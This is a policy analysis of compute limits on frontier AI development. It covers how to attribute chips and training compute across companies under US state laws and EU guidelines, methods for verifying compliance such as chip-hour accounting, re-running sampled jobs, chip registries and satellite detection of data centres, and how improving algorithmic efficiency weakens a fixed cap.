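Other = T − Σ Nᵢ

Until 15 April 2026, Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other", which made the world total about 5% too high. The correction brought the total back into line with Epoch AI's separate estimate of chip sales. A regulator could likewise check that the amounts it assigns to companies add up to an independent count of chips.

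Adding up companies' own declarations could produce much larger errors. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers. If the owner, Microsoft and the customer all declare the same chip, it is counted three times. Chips could also go uncounted. SpaceX might leave out Colossus 1 because it has rented the site to Anthropic, and Anthropic might leave it out because it doesn't own it. The regulator would then miss 276,000 H100e.

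Yearly totals also have to divide the compute from chips that change hands. Suppose Anthropic took over Colossus 1 halfway through a year. Anthropic and the previous user would each have had 276,000 H100e for six months, equivalent to 138,000 for a full year. Counting capacity on 31 December would assign the whole year's compute to Anthropic, while logging one user for each chip-hour would divide it correctly.

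Buying access to another company's model creates another overlap. Calero would count this spending towards the buyer's R&D compute, but the model runs on the seller's chips, and the seller would record the work as inference. A world total of all AI compute would therefore count the same operations twice, though a cap that covers only R&D would not.

### How state laws combine companies

California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws with the same core definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's governor signed the final amendments to the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, as the firm reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois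 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The amended New York law takes effect the same day.

All three laws treat companies as affiliates if one controls the other or if the same person controls both, directly or through intermediaries. But affiliates matter only for the revenue test. For example, a lab that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and has annual revenue of $200 million is a "large frontier developer" under California's SB 53 if its parent has annual revenue of $400 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law. If the lab and its parent had each trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, neither would be a frontier developer, because the law doesn't add their compute together.

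Like California, New York and Illinois also count the compute used for later changes to a model towards its total, so a developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has crossed the threshold. The rules are less clear when one company modifies another's model. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used enough compute to pass the threshold, or intend to do so. A start-up that uses 10^24 FLOP to adapt someone else's frontier model is therefore probably not a frontier developer. The Illinois definition is slightly less explicit about whose compute counts.

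The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define a "person" to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". California's list of definitions has no entry for "person". If ten companies pooled their chips to train one model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, New York and Illinois could treat the whole group as the model's developer.

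Suppose instead that each of the ten companies trains its own model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Together they would use 9 × 10^26 FLOP, nine times the threshold and nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4. None of them would be a frontier developer, even if they had planned the work together, because no single model would have passed 10^26 FLOP. Under the broad definition of a person, a group can count as the developer of one model, but the compute used for several models still isn't added together.

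The laws do require some information that would help a regulator find connections between companies. In New York and Illinois, a privately held large frontier developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. New York's list must also include anyone who owned that much during the previous five years. But only companies that have already passed the compute and revenue thresholds have to file, so the ten companies in the example would not have to disclose their owners.

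These definitions may change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify which developers they cover. This requirement favours tests based on ownership and contracts, since operational control is hard to establish without a company's internal records.

### How Europe counts a model's compute

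The European Union's guidelines treat anything the original provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, or has someone else do on its behalf, as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The provider therefore can't restart the compute count by giving a new version a new name.

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the EU guidelines count all computation that contributes directly to setting the model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Suppose a provider uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 10^24 for fine-tuning and 2 × 10^24 for generating training text. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold of 10^25, but it would be 9 × 10^24 without the synthetic data.

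A company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it can use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also uses 10^23 FLOP to help identify general-purpose models. The modifying company's obligations cover only its own changes.

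The one-third test is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the underlying question, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. The test suits a single modification better than a series of them. If four companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, the final model would have used 2.2 times the original compute, but no company would have crossed the one-third threshold.

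Providers may estimate their compute as long as the estimate is within 30% of the true figure, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). That margin, like the Frontier Model Forum's 5% tolerance, is meant for single models, and it would be far too wide for a company's total.

### Counting everything that led to a model

Draft rules for international limits, posted online in 2023, would have counted every computation in a model's causal history back to September 2021. That includes the training of any model it started from, of any model that generated some of its training data, and of the models those had depended on, and so on back to the cut-off date. A developer that started from random numbers and trained only on data that provably existed before that date would not have had to trace anything further. Aguirre's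 limit in Keep the Future Human uses a similar count.

This goes well beyond counting the work of generating synthetic data, and there is a good reason for it. A small model that learns from a large one acquires some of the large model's abilities, so its own training compute understates what it can do. But the method doesn't work for a total. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and uses its answers to train ten small models with 10^24 FLOP each:

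- the causal history of each small model comes to 5.01 × 10^26 FLOP
- the ten histories add up to 5.01 × 10^27 FLOP
- the operations performed come to 5 × 10^26 + 10 × 10^24 = 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Adding the ten histories together counts the large model's training ten times. For an aggregate limit, each operation should count once, against the actor that performed it or had it performed.

The count also becomes less informative as AI-generated text spreads. Most large collections of recent web pages include text from chatbots. Under a strict reading of the rule, the total for any model trained on those pages would include the compute used to train the chatbots. A university's small model and a frontier company's largest one could then have similar totals, mostly made up of other companies' compute. A workable rule would need a minimum, so that it counts a model's compute only if that model produced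 a substantial part of the data.

### Separate developers, shared projects

Joint ventures are the simplest form of collaboration to count, because a contract normally records who takes part. Suppose three companies each own a third of a venture with 600,000 H100e. Counting the whole venture against each company gives a total of 1.8 million, three times the real number. Dividing it by ownership gives each company 200,000. Giving the venture its own allowance would keep the total correct under a field-wide limit, but under company caps it would let the three owners use more compute than their own caps allow.

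Dividing the compute by ownership share seems the best default, except where one partner decides what the chips run. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for corporate emissions, lets each company choose whether to count emissions by ownership share or by control. A compute limit couldn't allow that choice, because two partners might choose differently and leave some of the chips uncounted.

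Shared research is harder, because the collaborators may use their own chips for their own experiments and exchange only the findings. Let n developers each use C operations, and let s be the share of each one's work that is as useful to the others as their own. Each developer then benefits from an effective amount of research compute E:

E = C × (1 + (n − 1) × s)

For ten developers with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, E is 9 × 10^25 if they share nothing, about 2.9 × 10^26 if they share a quarter of their work, and 9 × 10^26 if they share everything. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has measured s, the fraction of work shared, but it shows why adding up the developers' compute gives an upper limit. If the ten developers work in secret and repeat each other's experiments, together they may discover little more than one of them would alone.

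A strict rule could also easily apply to ordinary science. Each developer in the example is at 90% of the threshold, so E passes 10^26 once s exceeds about 1.2%, and reading one another's papers might be enough to exceed that. A regulator that treated every exchange of useful ideas as joint work would end up treating most of the field as a single developer.

Developers can also share a single training run across many sites. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes training on chips in several data centres at once, so the method works for a leading model when one company controls the sites and the network. Independent participants connected over the internet have managed much less. In 2026 a group of them published Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that they had trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run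 took:

6 × 7.2 × 10^10 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. It shows that people who don't share an employer or a building can train a fairly large model together, but not that they can match a frontier company.

Splitting training across sites makes little difference to a limit on one company's total, because the company's chips count wherever they are. Anthropic's presumed 470,000 H100e in Indiana would be added to the chips it rents in Memphis. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is also the likely user of an Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e. The number of sites matters for limits on individual clusters. It also matters when the sites belong to different actors, because a regulator looking at each site separately could miss the joint project.

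### One limit per company, or one for the field

The way a regulator assigns compute to companies matters a lot for a cap on each company but hardly at all for a limit on the whole field. Counting Colossus 1 under Anthropic instead of SpaceX changes both companies' totals by hundreds of thousands of H100e but leaves the field's total the same. Under a field-wide limit, the regulator mainly has to count every chip exactly once.

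Company caps also limit total compute less effectively when developers rent their chips. If a government had capped each of the five largest developers at 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had to give up about 740,000, DeepMind 580,000 and Anthropic 190,000. The five developers' total would have fallen from 6.1 million to 4.6 million. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips would have gone back to the cloud companies, which could have rented all 930,000 H100e to a sixth developer. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 shows how quickly a whole data centre can change users.

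Spreading the same chips among more developers may help if the government fears one company getting far ahead, because no single developer could use all the chips for its own research. It helps much less if the government fears the field's general progress. This is partly why Calero thinks a limit on the whole field might also be necessary.

One difficulty with a field-wide limit is deciding who belongs to the field. About 10 million of the estimated 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 were outside the five largest developers, serving smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, scientific research and many other purposes. Including all of them would restrict much harmless work, but if the limit covered only frontier research, the regulator would have to classify what thousands of organisations do.

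It would also be unclear who had broken the rule if the field exceeded its limit. Suppose a government allowed 10^28 FLOP of frontier research a year, first come, first served. Each company would rush to use as much as it could in January, before its competitors did. So the government would have to divide the total into allowances, and the disputes about ownership and control would return. They would be less serious, though, because a mistaken decision would move compute from one allowance to another without raising the total.

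A field-wide limit with individual allowances and a maximum for each company therefore seems more reliable than company caps alone. If a government can set only company caps, it should at least lower those caps when new developers enter, or require new developers to obtain part of an existing allowance.

### Evidence of a common purpose

Calero accepts that company caps would need a way to stop a developer from splitting itself up, or to add related entities together. Common control is the easiest justification for adding them together, and the state laws already define affiliates in a way that a compute limit could use. Companies with different owners that work towards one result are harder cases.

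An agreement between companies to train one model, or to divide a research programme and pool the unpublished results, would be strong evidence of common purpose. One company's power to choose which jobs run on another company's chips would also be strong evidence. Transfers of model parameters or private training code are weaker evidence by themselves, because companies license both for ordinary reasons. They would be stronger evidence if the recipient continued the same training run or the companies shared the resulting model.

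Other connections are too common to be strong evidence of cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all rented from or supplied one another's cloud providers, and researchers throughout the field read the same papers and build on the same open models. A shared minority investor may have no influence over research. Even if ten companies all stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, they may not be cooperating, because a threshold at 10^26 gives each its own reason to stay just below it.

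Other areas of law deal with similar problems by looking for an agreement. US securities law treats investors as one owner if they act as a group in buying, holding or selling a company's shares, so they can't avoid disclosure by each staying below 5%. US courts look for evidence beyond similar prices before they infer that competitors agreed to fix them. A compute regulator could likewise treat ten similar training runs as a reason to ask questions, and add their compute together only if it found an agreement or evidence of joint direction.

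It should also add only the compute the companies use for the joint project. Suppose two developers with 800,000 H100e each devote 50,000 each to a shared model. The project uses 100,000 H100e, which is the amount to test against a limit on joint projects. Treating the developers as one company with 1.6 million H100e would put them over a cap of 1 million because of work using a sixteenth of their chips. Many companies would respond by ending the collaboration, including any joint safety research.

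Exemptions can protect some of this work. New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent they do academic research on AI models. A compute limit could similarly exempt joint safety tests and published research below a certain size. A university exemption would need its own ceiling if companies could supply the chips, because a frontier developer might otherwise move a large project to a university.

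A regulator should need more evidence to add actors' compute together when the consequences are more serious. If the group only has to register and report its training runs, a mistake creates some unnecessary paperwork, and a written agreement to share unpublished results could be enough evidence. If the group must stop training, a mistake could shut down ten independent companies, so the regulator should have to show that they were working on the same project and that their combined compute contributed to it. Companies would also need a way to find out whether a partner's compute counts toward their total before they start training, since they can't undo a training run afterward.

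## How could compliance with a limit be checked?

A company that reports its compute use can mislead the regulator by misdescribing what its chips did or by leaving some of them out. So the regulator has to check that the report is accurate and complete. A rule about one known model may need only the accuracy check. If the law requires safety tests before release, for example, an inspector can examine the model and its test results without knowing what other chips the company has.

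Checking a limit on total compute requires verifying both that the company's report is accurate and that it is complete. Suppose a company is allowed to use 10^28 FLOP for research in a year and reports using 9 × 10^27. Even if every entry in the report is true, the company has broken the limit if it used another 2 × 10^27 FLOP for research at a site it didn't report. A complete list of sites wouldn't be enough either, because the company could label research as customer service. A cap on the number of chips avoids the labelling problem because it applies regardless of what the chips are used for.

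*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the check for completeness into a search for undeclared work at known sites and a search for undeclared sites. A developer that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so strengthening the others adds little. It could also break the rule a little in several places. If inspectors could overlook 5% of a company's compute at known sites and another 5% at hidden ones, the company could exceed its limit by 10%. Each check therefore has to allow a smaller error than the rule allows in total.

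### Records, auditors and employees

Inspectors can most easily start with the company's own logs of the jobs run on its chips, and compare them with its accounts. If a developer rents its chips, the supplier also has separate records. For example, a cloud company knows how many chip-hours it billed to Anthropic, even if it doesn't know what Anthropic ran. DeepMind uses chips that Google owns, so it has no outside supplier for those chips whose records inspectors could check.

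Records contain only what the company chose to write down, so several proposals also put auditors inside the company. The AI Futures Project lists increasing levels of access, from public information to answers to set questions, an employee's view of internal systems, and finally direct measurement of how the company uses its compute. Permanent inspectors have a precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way.

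Large AI projects are hard to keep secret from the people who work on them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. Any of them might report a violation, especially if offered a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues propose that companies send relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit doesn't stand out.

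Governments could set up these measures quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team. The measures may also become less effective as AI agents do more of the research, because fewer people would know what the chips were doing.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors can check for undeclared work at a known site with "compute accounting". They count the chip-hours the site had available, subtract those the declared jobs needed, and see whether enough remain for a violation. This is difficult because the chip-hours a job needs depend on the utilisation rate, which can range from below 1% to around 90% for different work, hardware and software.

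Suppose a site runs 100,000 H100s for 30 days, or 72 million chip-hours, and its owner declares a single training run of 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run needs about 70 million chip-hours, which accounts for almost all of the available time. But if the owner's engineers secretly reached 50%, the run took only 56 million. The remaining 16 million would allow a hidden run of about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, larger than GPT-4's training run.

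Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors assume that every job ran efficiently. An honest company with slow software might then be unable to account for all its chip-hours. To reduce false alarms, inspectors could base the assumed efficiency on what similar clusters have achieved and help the company improve its software. If doubts remained, they could ask for clarification, then investigate, and eventually demand that the site pause its work.

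Inspectors could also use power meters to estimate the work done, by multiplying the energy the chips used by the number of operations they perform per joule. The number of operations per joule changes with the kind of arithmetic, the chip's clock speed and its temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Recalculating discarded results also takes energy, so an estimate based on energy can overstate the useful operations. Inspectors could still use meters to detect that a supposedly idle site is busy.

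### Repeating some of the work

Compute accounting is only as accurate as the list of declared jobs, so inspectors also need evidence that those jobs took place. During training, a developer can save copies of the model at intervals. An inspector could choose one at random, run the declared code on the declared data from that point, and check whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy.

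A sample can reveal a good deal. Suppose a share f of the declared segments is false and re-running a false segment always exposes it. The chance of catching at least one after n random checks is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Sampling is much better at finding large violations than small ones. If 5% of the segments are false, 60 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. If only 1% are false, 60 checks give a 45% chance, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

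A false segment may sometimes pass, because a developer might design data or code that makes a run it never performed look genuine. Researchers don't yet have reliable tests for this. Work done by a model that serves customers is also hard to check by repeating it, because the same question can produce different answers. The model's output is often partly random, and tiny rounding differences can change it. Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles and think developers could remove all of them, for example by recording the random numbers.

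### Watching the network and the chips

When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange data. Inspectors could attach devices called network taps, record a random sample of this traffic, and compare it with what the declared job should produce. The taps would have to read the data, which means leaving it unencrypted or sharing the key. Capturing all the traffic between chips would also require manufacturers to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

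A simpler measure would restrict the connections between chips instead of reading the traffic on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The link could carry text to and from users but not the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code.

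Such a limit would suit a rule that reserves chips for customers, but it couldn't show whether the chips were serving customers or the company's own researchers.

The most detailed evidence could come from the chips. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed record of each job. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on private data without showing the data to each other. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

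These features aren't yet secure enough to rely on against a hostile government. Intel reports that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and AMD. Fixing a hardware flaw usually means replacing the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree about whether chip-based checks between states can work. The most optimistic expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

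| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Records, auditors, interviews and whistleblowers | What people in the company know or wrote down | Usable now |
| Site inspections and cameras | That declared chips are where the owner reported them | Usable now, with access |
| Chip-hour and power accounting | Large amounts of unexplained work | Basic meters exist, but estimates of the work done need better methods |
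| Repeating a sample of jobs | That declared jobs took place | Needs secure sites for the checks and better tests for faked jobs |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declared jobs | Needs development, and redesigned hardware for full coverage |
| Limits on connections between chips | That a group of chips can't easily join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
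| Reporting by the chips | What ran on each chip | Features exist but aren't secure against a state |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that inspectors could verify, now or soon, the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and inference. Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful about telling training from other work. They assume that the developer has a government's resources and is trying to cheat, whereas the board's list includes audits that depend on some access and trust. Both could be right, because inspectors who can talk to the staff and read the code rely less on power measurements.

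### Finding chips that nobody declared

All of these methods start from a known site. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to see how much of the world's compute outsiders can already find. Of 20.2 million H100e, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to named owners, but it had located facilities holding only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. The 4.5 million H100e without a named owner is more than two and a half times OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

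About 1.1 million of the untraced H100e are in the Chinese total, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of this, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound holds only if the known owners haven't hidden any of their own chips. Tracing a chip to a company also doesn't show which building it is in.

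Epoch AI was looking for large sites and used public sources, so a government with legal powers could find many more. It could also require a chip registry, which records where each AI chip is and who owns it, and have inspectors visit a random sample. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly train one model across several sites, and the chip supply chain has far fewer places to watch.

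Chip tracking would begin at the factory and continue through testing, packaging and delivery to a declared site. Inspectors could watch the chip factories, TSMC's advanced packaging plants, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. At present, a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex for a country to build in secret. Thieves could still take chips in transit, and a small theft matters more when the limit is low.

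After delivery, inspectors could use cameras and repeat visits to check that the chips had not been moved. Servers around the world might also locate future chips by timing their replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could send replies from somewhere else.

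If the registry captured every new chip, inspectors would only have to search for chips sold before it opened. That is a good reason to start the registry early. Cumulative sales tripled during 2025, so a registry that opened at the end of 2024 would have left about a third as many chips to find as one that opened a year later.

### Why 10 megawatts matters

The search for hidden sites relies partly on satellite images and electricity data. A site with about 10,000 H100e draws roughly 10 MW, nearly all of which turns into heat. To remove that much heat, operators normally use cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. Such a site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual in satellite images.

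The table shows how the signs get weaker as sites get smaller. The last two columns give the time each site would need, at 40% utilisation, to reach the lowest and highest compute thresholds at which the treaty drafts would ban training.

| Site, in H100e | Power | Typical cooling | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
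| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units, as on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |

Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which identifies data centres in satellite photographs, found every site above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

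Electricity data have a similar weakness. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, which is probably too low but suggests there are few enough to investigate one by one. There were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses also use about that much power. Even a steady 10 MW doesn't prove that a building contains AI chips, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also use power steadily. Better chips will also let operators run more compute on less than 10 MW. At the efficiencies given earlier, 10 MW runs about 6,900 H100s, or enough GB200s to match 12,100 H100s.

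For these reasons, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the permitted size falls. Inspectors can watch a declared chip just as closely whether the limit is 100 chips or 100,000, and if their instruments fail, they can cut the site's power. New chips still come from a handful of companies, which governments could order to stop production. But inspectors can't watch or switch off a site they haven't found. The conclusion covers only technical feasibility, and legal and commercial obstacles might make the other parts fail earlier.

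The weakness matters much less for a cap on a large company's total compute than for a low limit on single training runs. A hidden site of 10,000 H100e could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days, but it would add only 1% to the compute of a company with a million H100e. To double its compute in secret, the company would need a hundred such sites, each with its own chips, power supply and staff.

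Research is harder to police. According to Scher, developers could have developed around half of the innovations behind two leading models on fewer than eight H100e. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments are easier to notice because they use more compute.

Compliance is harder to check when someone deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Concealment also usually takes more money and involves more people who might talk. Estimates for hidden sites are very uncertain because intelligence agencies would hold the most relevant evidence.

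### Companies and rival states

The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside companies and government enforcement should be enough to check compliance with a domestic rule, or perhaps just interviews and whistleblowers if the penalties are harsh. This seems plausible, though nobody has tested it on a compute limit. A company would have to hide a secret data centre from its suppliers, power company and employees, and the government could search the building and prosecute the managers. The group would also add software that produces tamper-resistant records, which a company could probably falsify only by interfering with its own machines.

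The government could also check compliance through cloud companies. In a system that the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers technically feasible, a developer would notify the authorities before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notice before supplying the chips. To enforce a limit on total compute, the cloud company would also have to report each customer's chip-hours. These reports would cover most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but only if they included chips rented abroad.

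In an agreement between rival states, these protections could all fail at once. A government that wanted to cheat could order the chip designer, the data centre and the developer to cooperate, and punish anyone who talked. The other side would need evidence that didn't depend on that government's honesty. This could come from foreign inspectors at the sites, measuring devices that both countries had examined, a chip registry and its own intelligence gathering. The AI Futures Project also stresses limiting "dark compute", the chips that no one monitors, before an agreement begins.

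Rival states have agreed to intrusive inspections before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and that state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so the convention offers little evidence of how well such inspections work.

If two countries needed an agreement before the technology for checking compliance was ready, they could give inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart think visits to data centres can often make up for missing technical tools. Countries could also switch off the chips they couldn't monitor. The AI Futures Project warns that, without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Under a domestic rule, auditors could do the checking at first while the chips kept running.

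### Protecting secrets

Thorough checks would give inspectors access to some of the most valuable secrets in the industry. Inspectors need the model, the code and the data to repeat a training run. A network tap could record customers' conversations, and a chip registry would give a rival state a list of data centres to attack or spy on. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

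One remedy is to do the checking in a place that both sides control. The developer would bring in its model and let out only a short result, such as "compliant" or "not compliant", while the inspectors would supply and operate the computers. Confidential computing aims to do the same on a single machine, although a state might be able to break it. AI systems could also do the auditing, since the inspectors could erase their memory after the check. Both sides would have to trust these systems to do the work, and it isn't clear when such systems will exist.

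Jobs that involve customers' data are harder to check, because inspectors can't repeat a job if the company has deleted the conversation, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep their data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping only a random sample for a short time, perhaps days. The inspectors would choose the sample from coded fingerprints of the conversations, without reading the conversations themselves. Large customers could store their own records and produce them on request. Small customers could be exempt, though each exemption would make the accounts less exact.

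The measuring devices could also be used for spying or sabotage. Both sides would therefore have to agree on one simple design, watch its manufacture and take some of the devices apart. Devices that can switch off chips are more dangerous, because whoever controls them could shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any order to switch off chips. They would also apply the system only to operations with thousands of chips, so that small companies and home computers would not be inspected.

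## Would a limit slow AI, and what would follow outside it and after it?

AI would keep improving even if every developer obeyed a compute limit, because researchers would keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. A limit would slow AI more if it also slowed that research. Its effect would also depend on developers it doesn't cover and on how it ends.

### How better methods weaken a fixed cap

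If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor g each year, then after t years a training run at a cap of C operations is worth this many operations with the first year's methods:

C × g^t

Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, if efficiency rises threefold a year, a run at the cap after two years would match a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the starting efficiency, nearly twice the compute estimated for Grok 4. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, it would match a run of 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about seven times the Grok 4 estimate. To stop the best permitted model from improving, a regulator would have to lower the cap over the two years to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the first case and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in the second.

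Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, gives roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares how much training compute successive models needed to reach the same overall capability. The reductions range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold a year, but the paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because it had so few models to compare.

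| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Worth of a 10^26 FLOP run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 4 × 10^26 to 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) | 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP (2.3 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^27) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10-fold | 10^28 FLOP |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Tadepalli's preferred figure, 3.2-fold a year, is for running models. It is based on how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen for open-weight models, after adjusting for better hardware. The other three estimates in his pool are for training, so his average applies only roughly to a cap on training.

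The gains also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older networks called LSTMs with transformers, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, all the improvements it tested together gave about an eightfold gain. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years for large models, or about 2.7-fold a year. For models trained with 10^16 FLOP, the ten-year gain could be only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. The slower progress in such small models would be little help to a regulator, because even the ban that Scher and colleagues propose is set at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred million times higher.

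At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch to transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Averages over a decade are therefore a poor guide to the next two years, which might bring another change of that size or none.

A fixed cap still slows progress considerably if methods merely keep improving at their old rate. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency grows threefold, the two together multiply what a run is worth by 15 a year, and a cap reduces that to 3. Assume that each equal multiplication brings an equal step in capability. The remaining speed is then:

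ln 3 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 41%

With twofold gains in efficiency it would be 30%, and with sixfold gains 53%. Tadepalli cites a similar estimate from a different kind of evidence, that better methods account for 46% of the growth in AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has recently doubled every 131 days, and would double about every 285 days if compute stopped growing and methods kept improving as before.

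### Would a cap slow the search for better methods?

Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a cap might also reduce g. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how many operations the experiments in the paper that introduced it took, and the combined speed of the hardware they ran on.

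He then considered two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits the operations a researcher or company may use in a period, such as 10^21 a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips they may own and use, such as the equivalent of five H100s. Even a very strict FLOP cap, set at the training compute of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. So would a very strict hardware cap of eight H100s, half the number that would require registration under the agreement Scher and colleagues drafted.

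The experiments in the transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total and ran on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat them in 28 hours. A quarter of the improvements took a negligible number of operations, but some of these needed many chips. To test ZeRO, a way of spreading a training job over many chips, researchers needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, but they didn't have to train a whole model. A hardware cap could have stopped that work, while a FLOP cap would have allowed it.

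Barnett's figures omit a lot of compute. They cover the experiments in the published papers but leave out failed attempts, earlier work the ideas built on, most later tests at larger scale, post-training, and the unpublished methods of closed companies. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop weak ones sooner, so the real effect of a cap could be smaller than he calculated.

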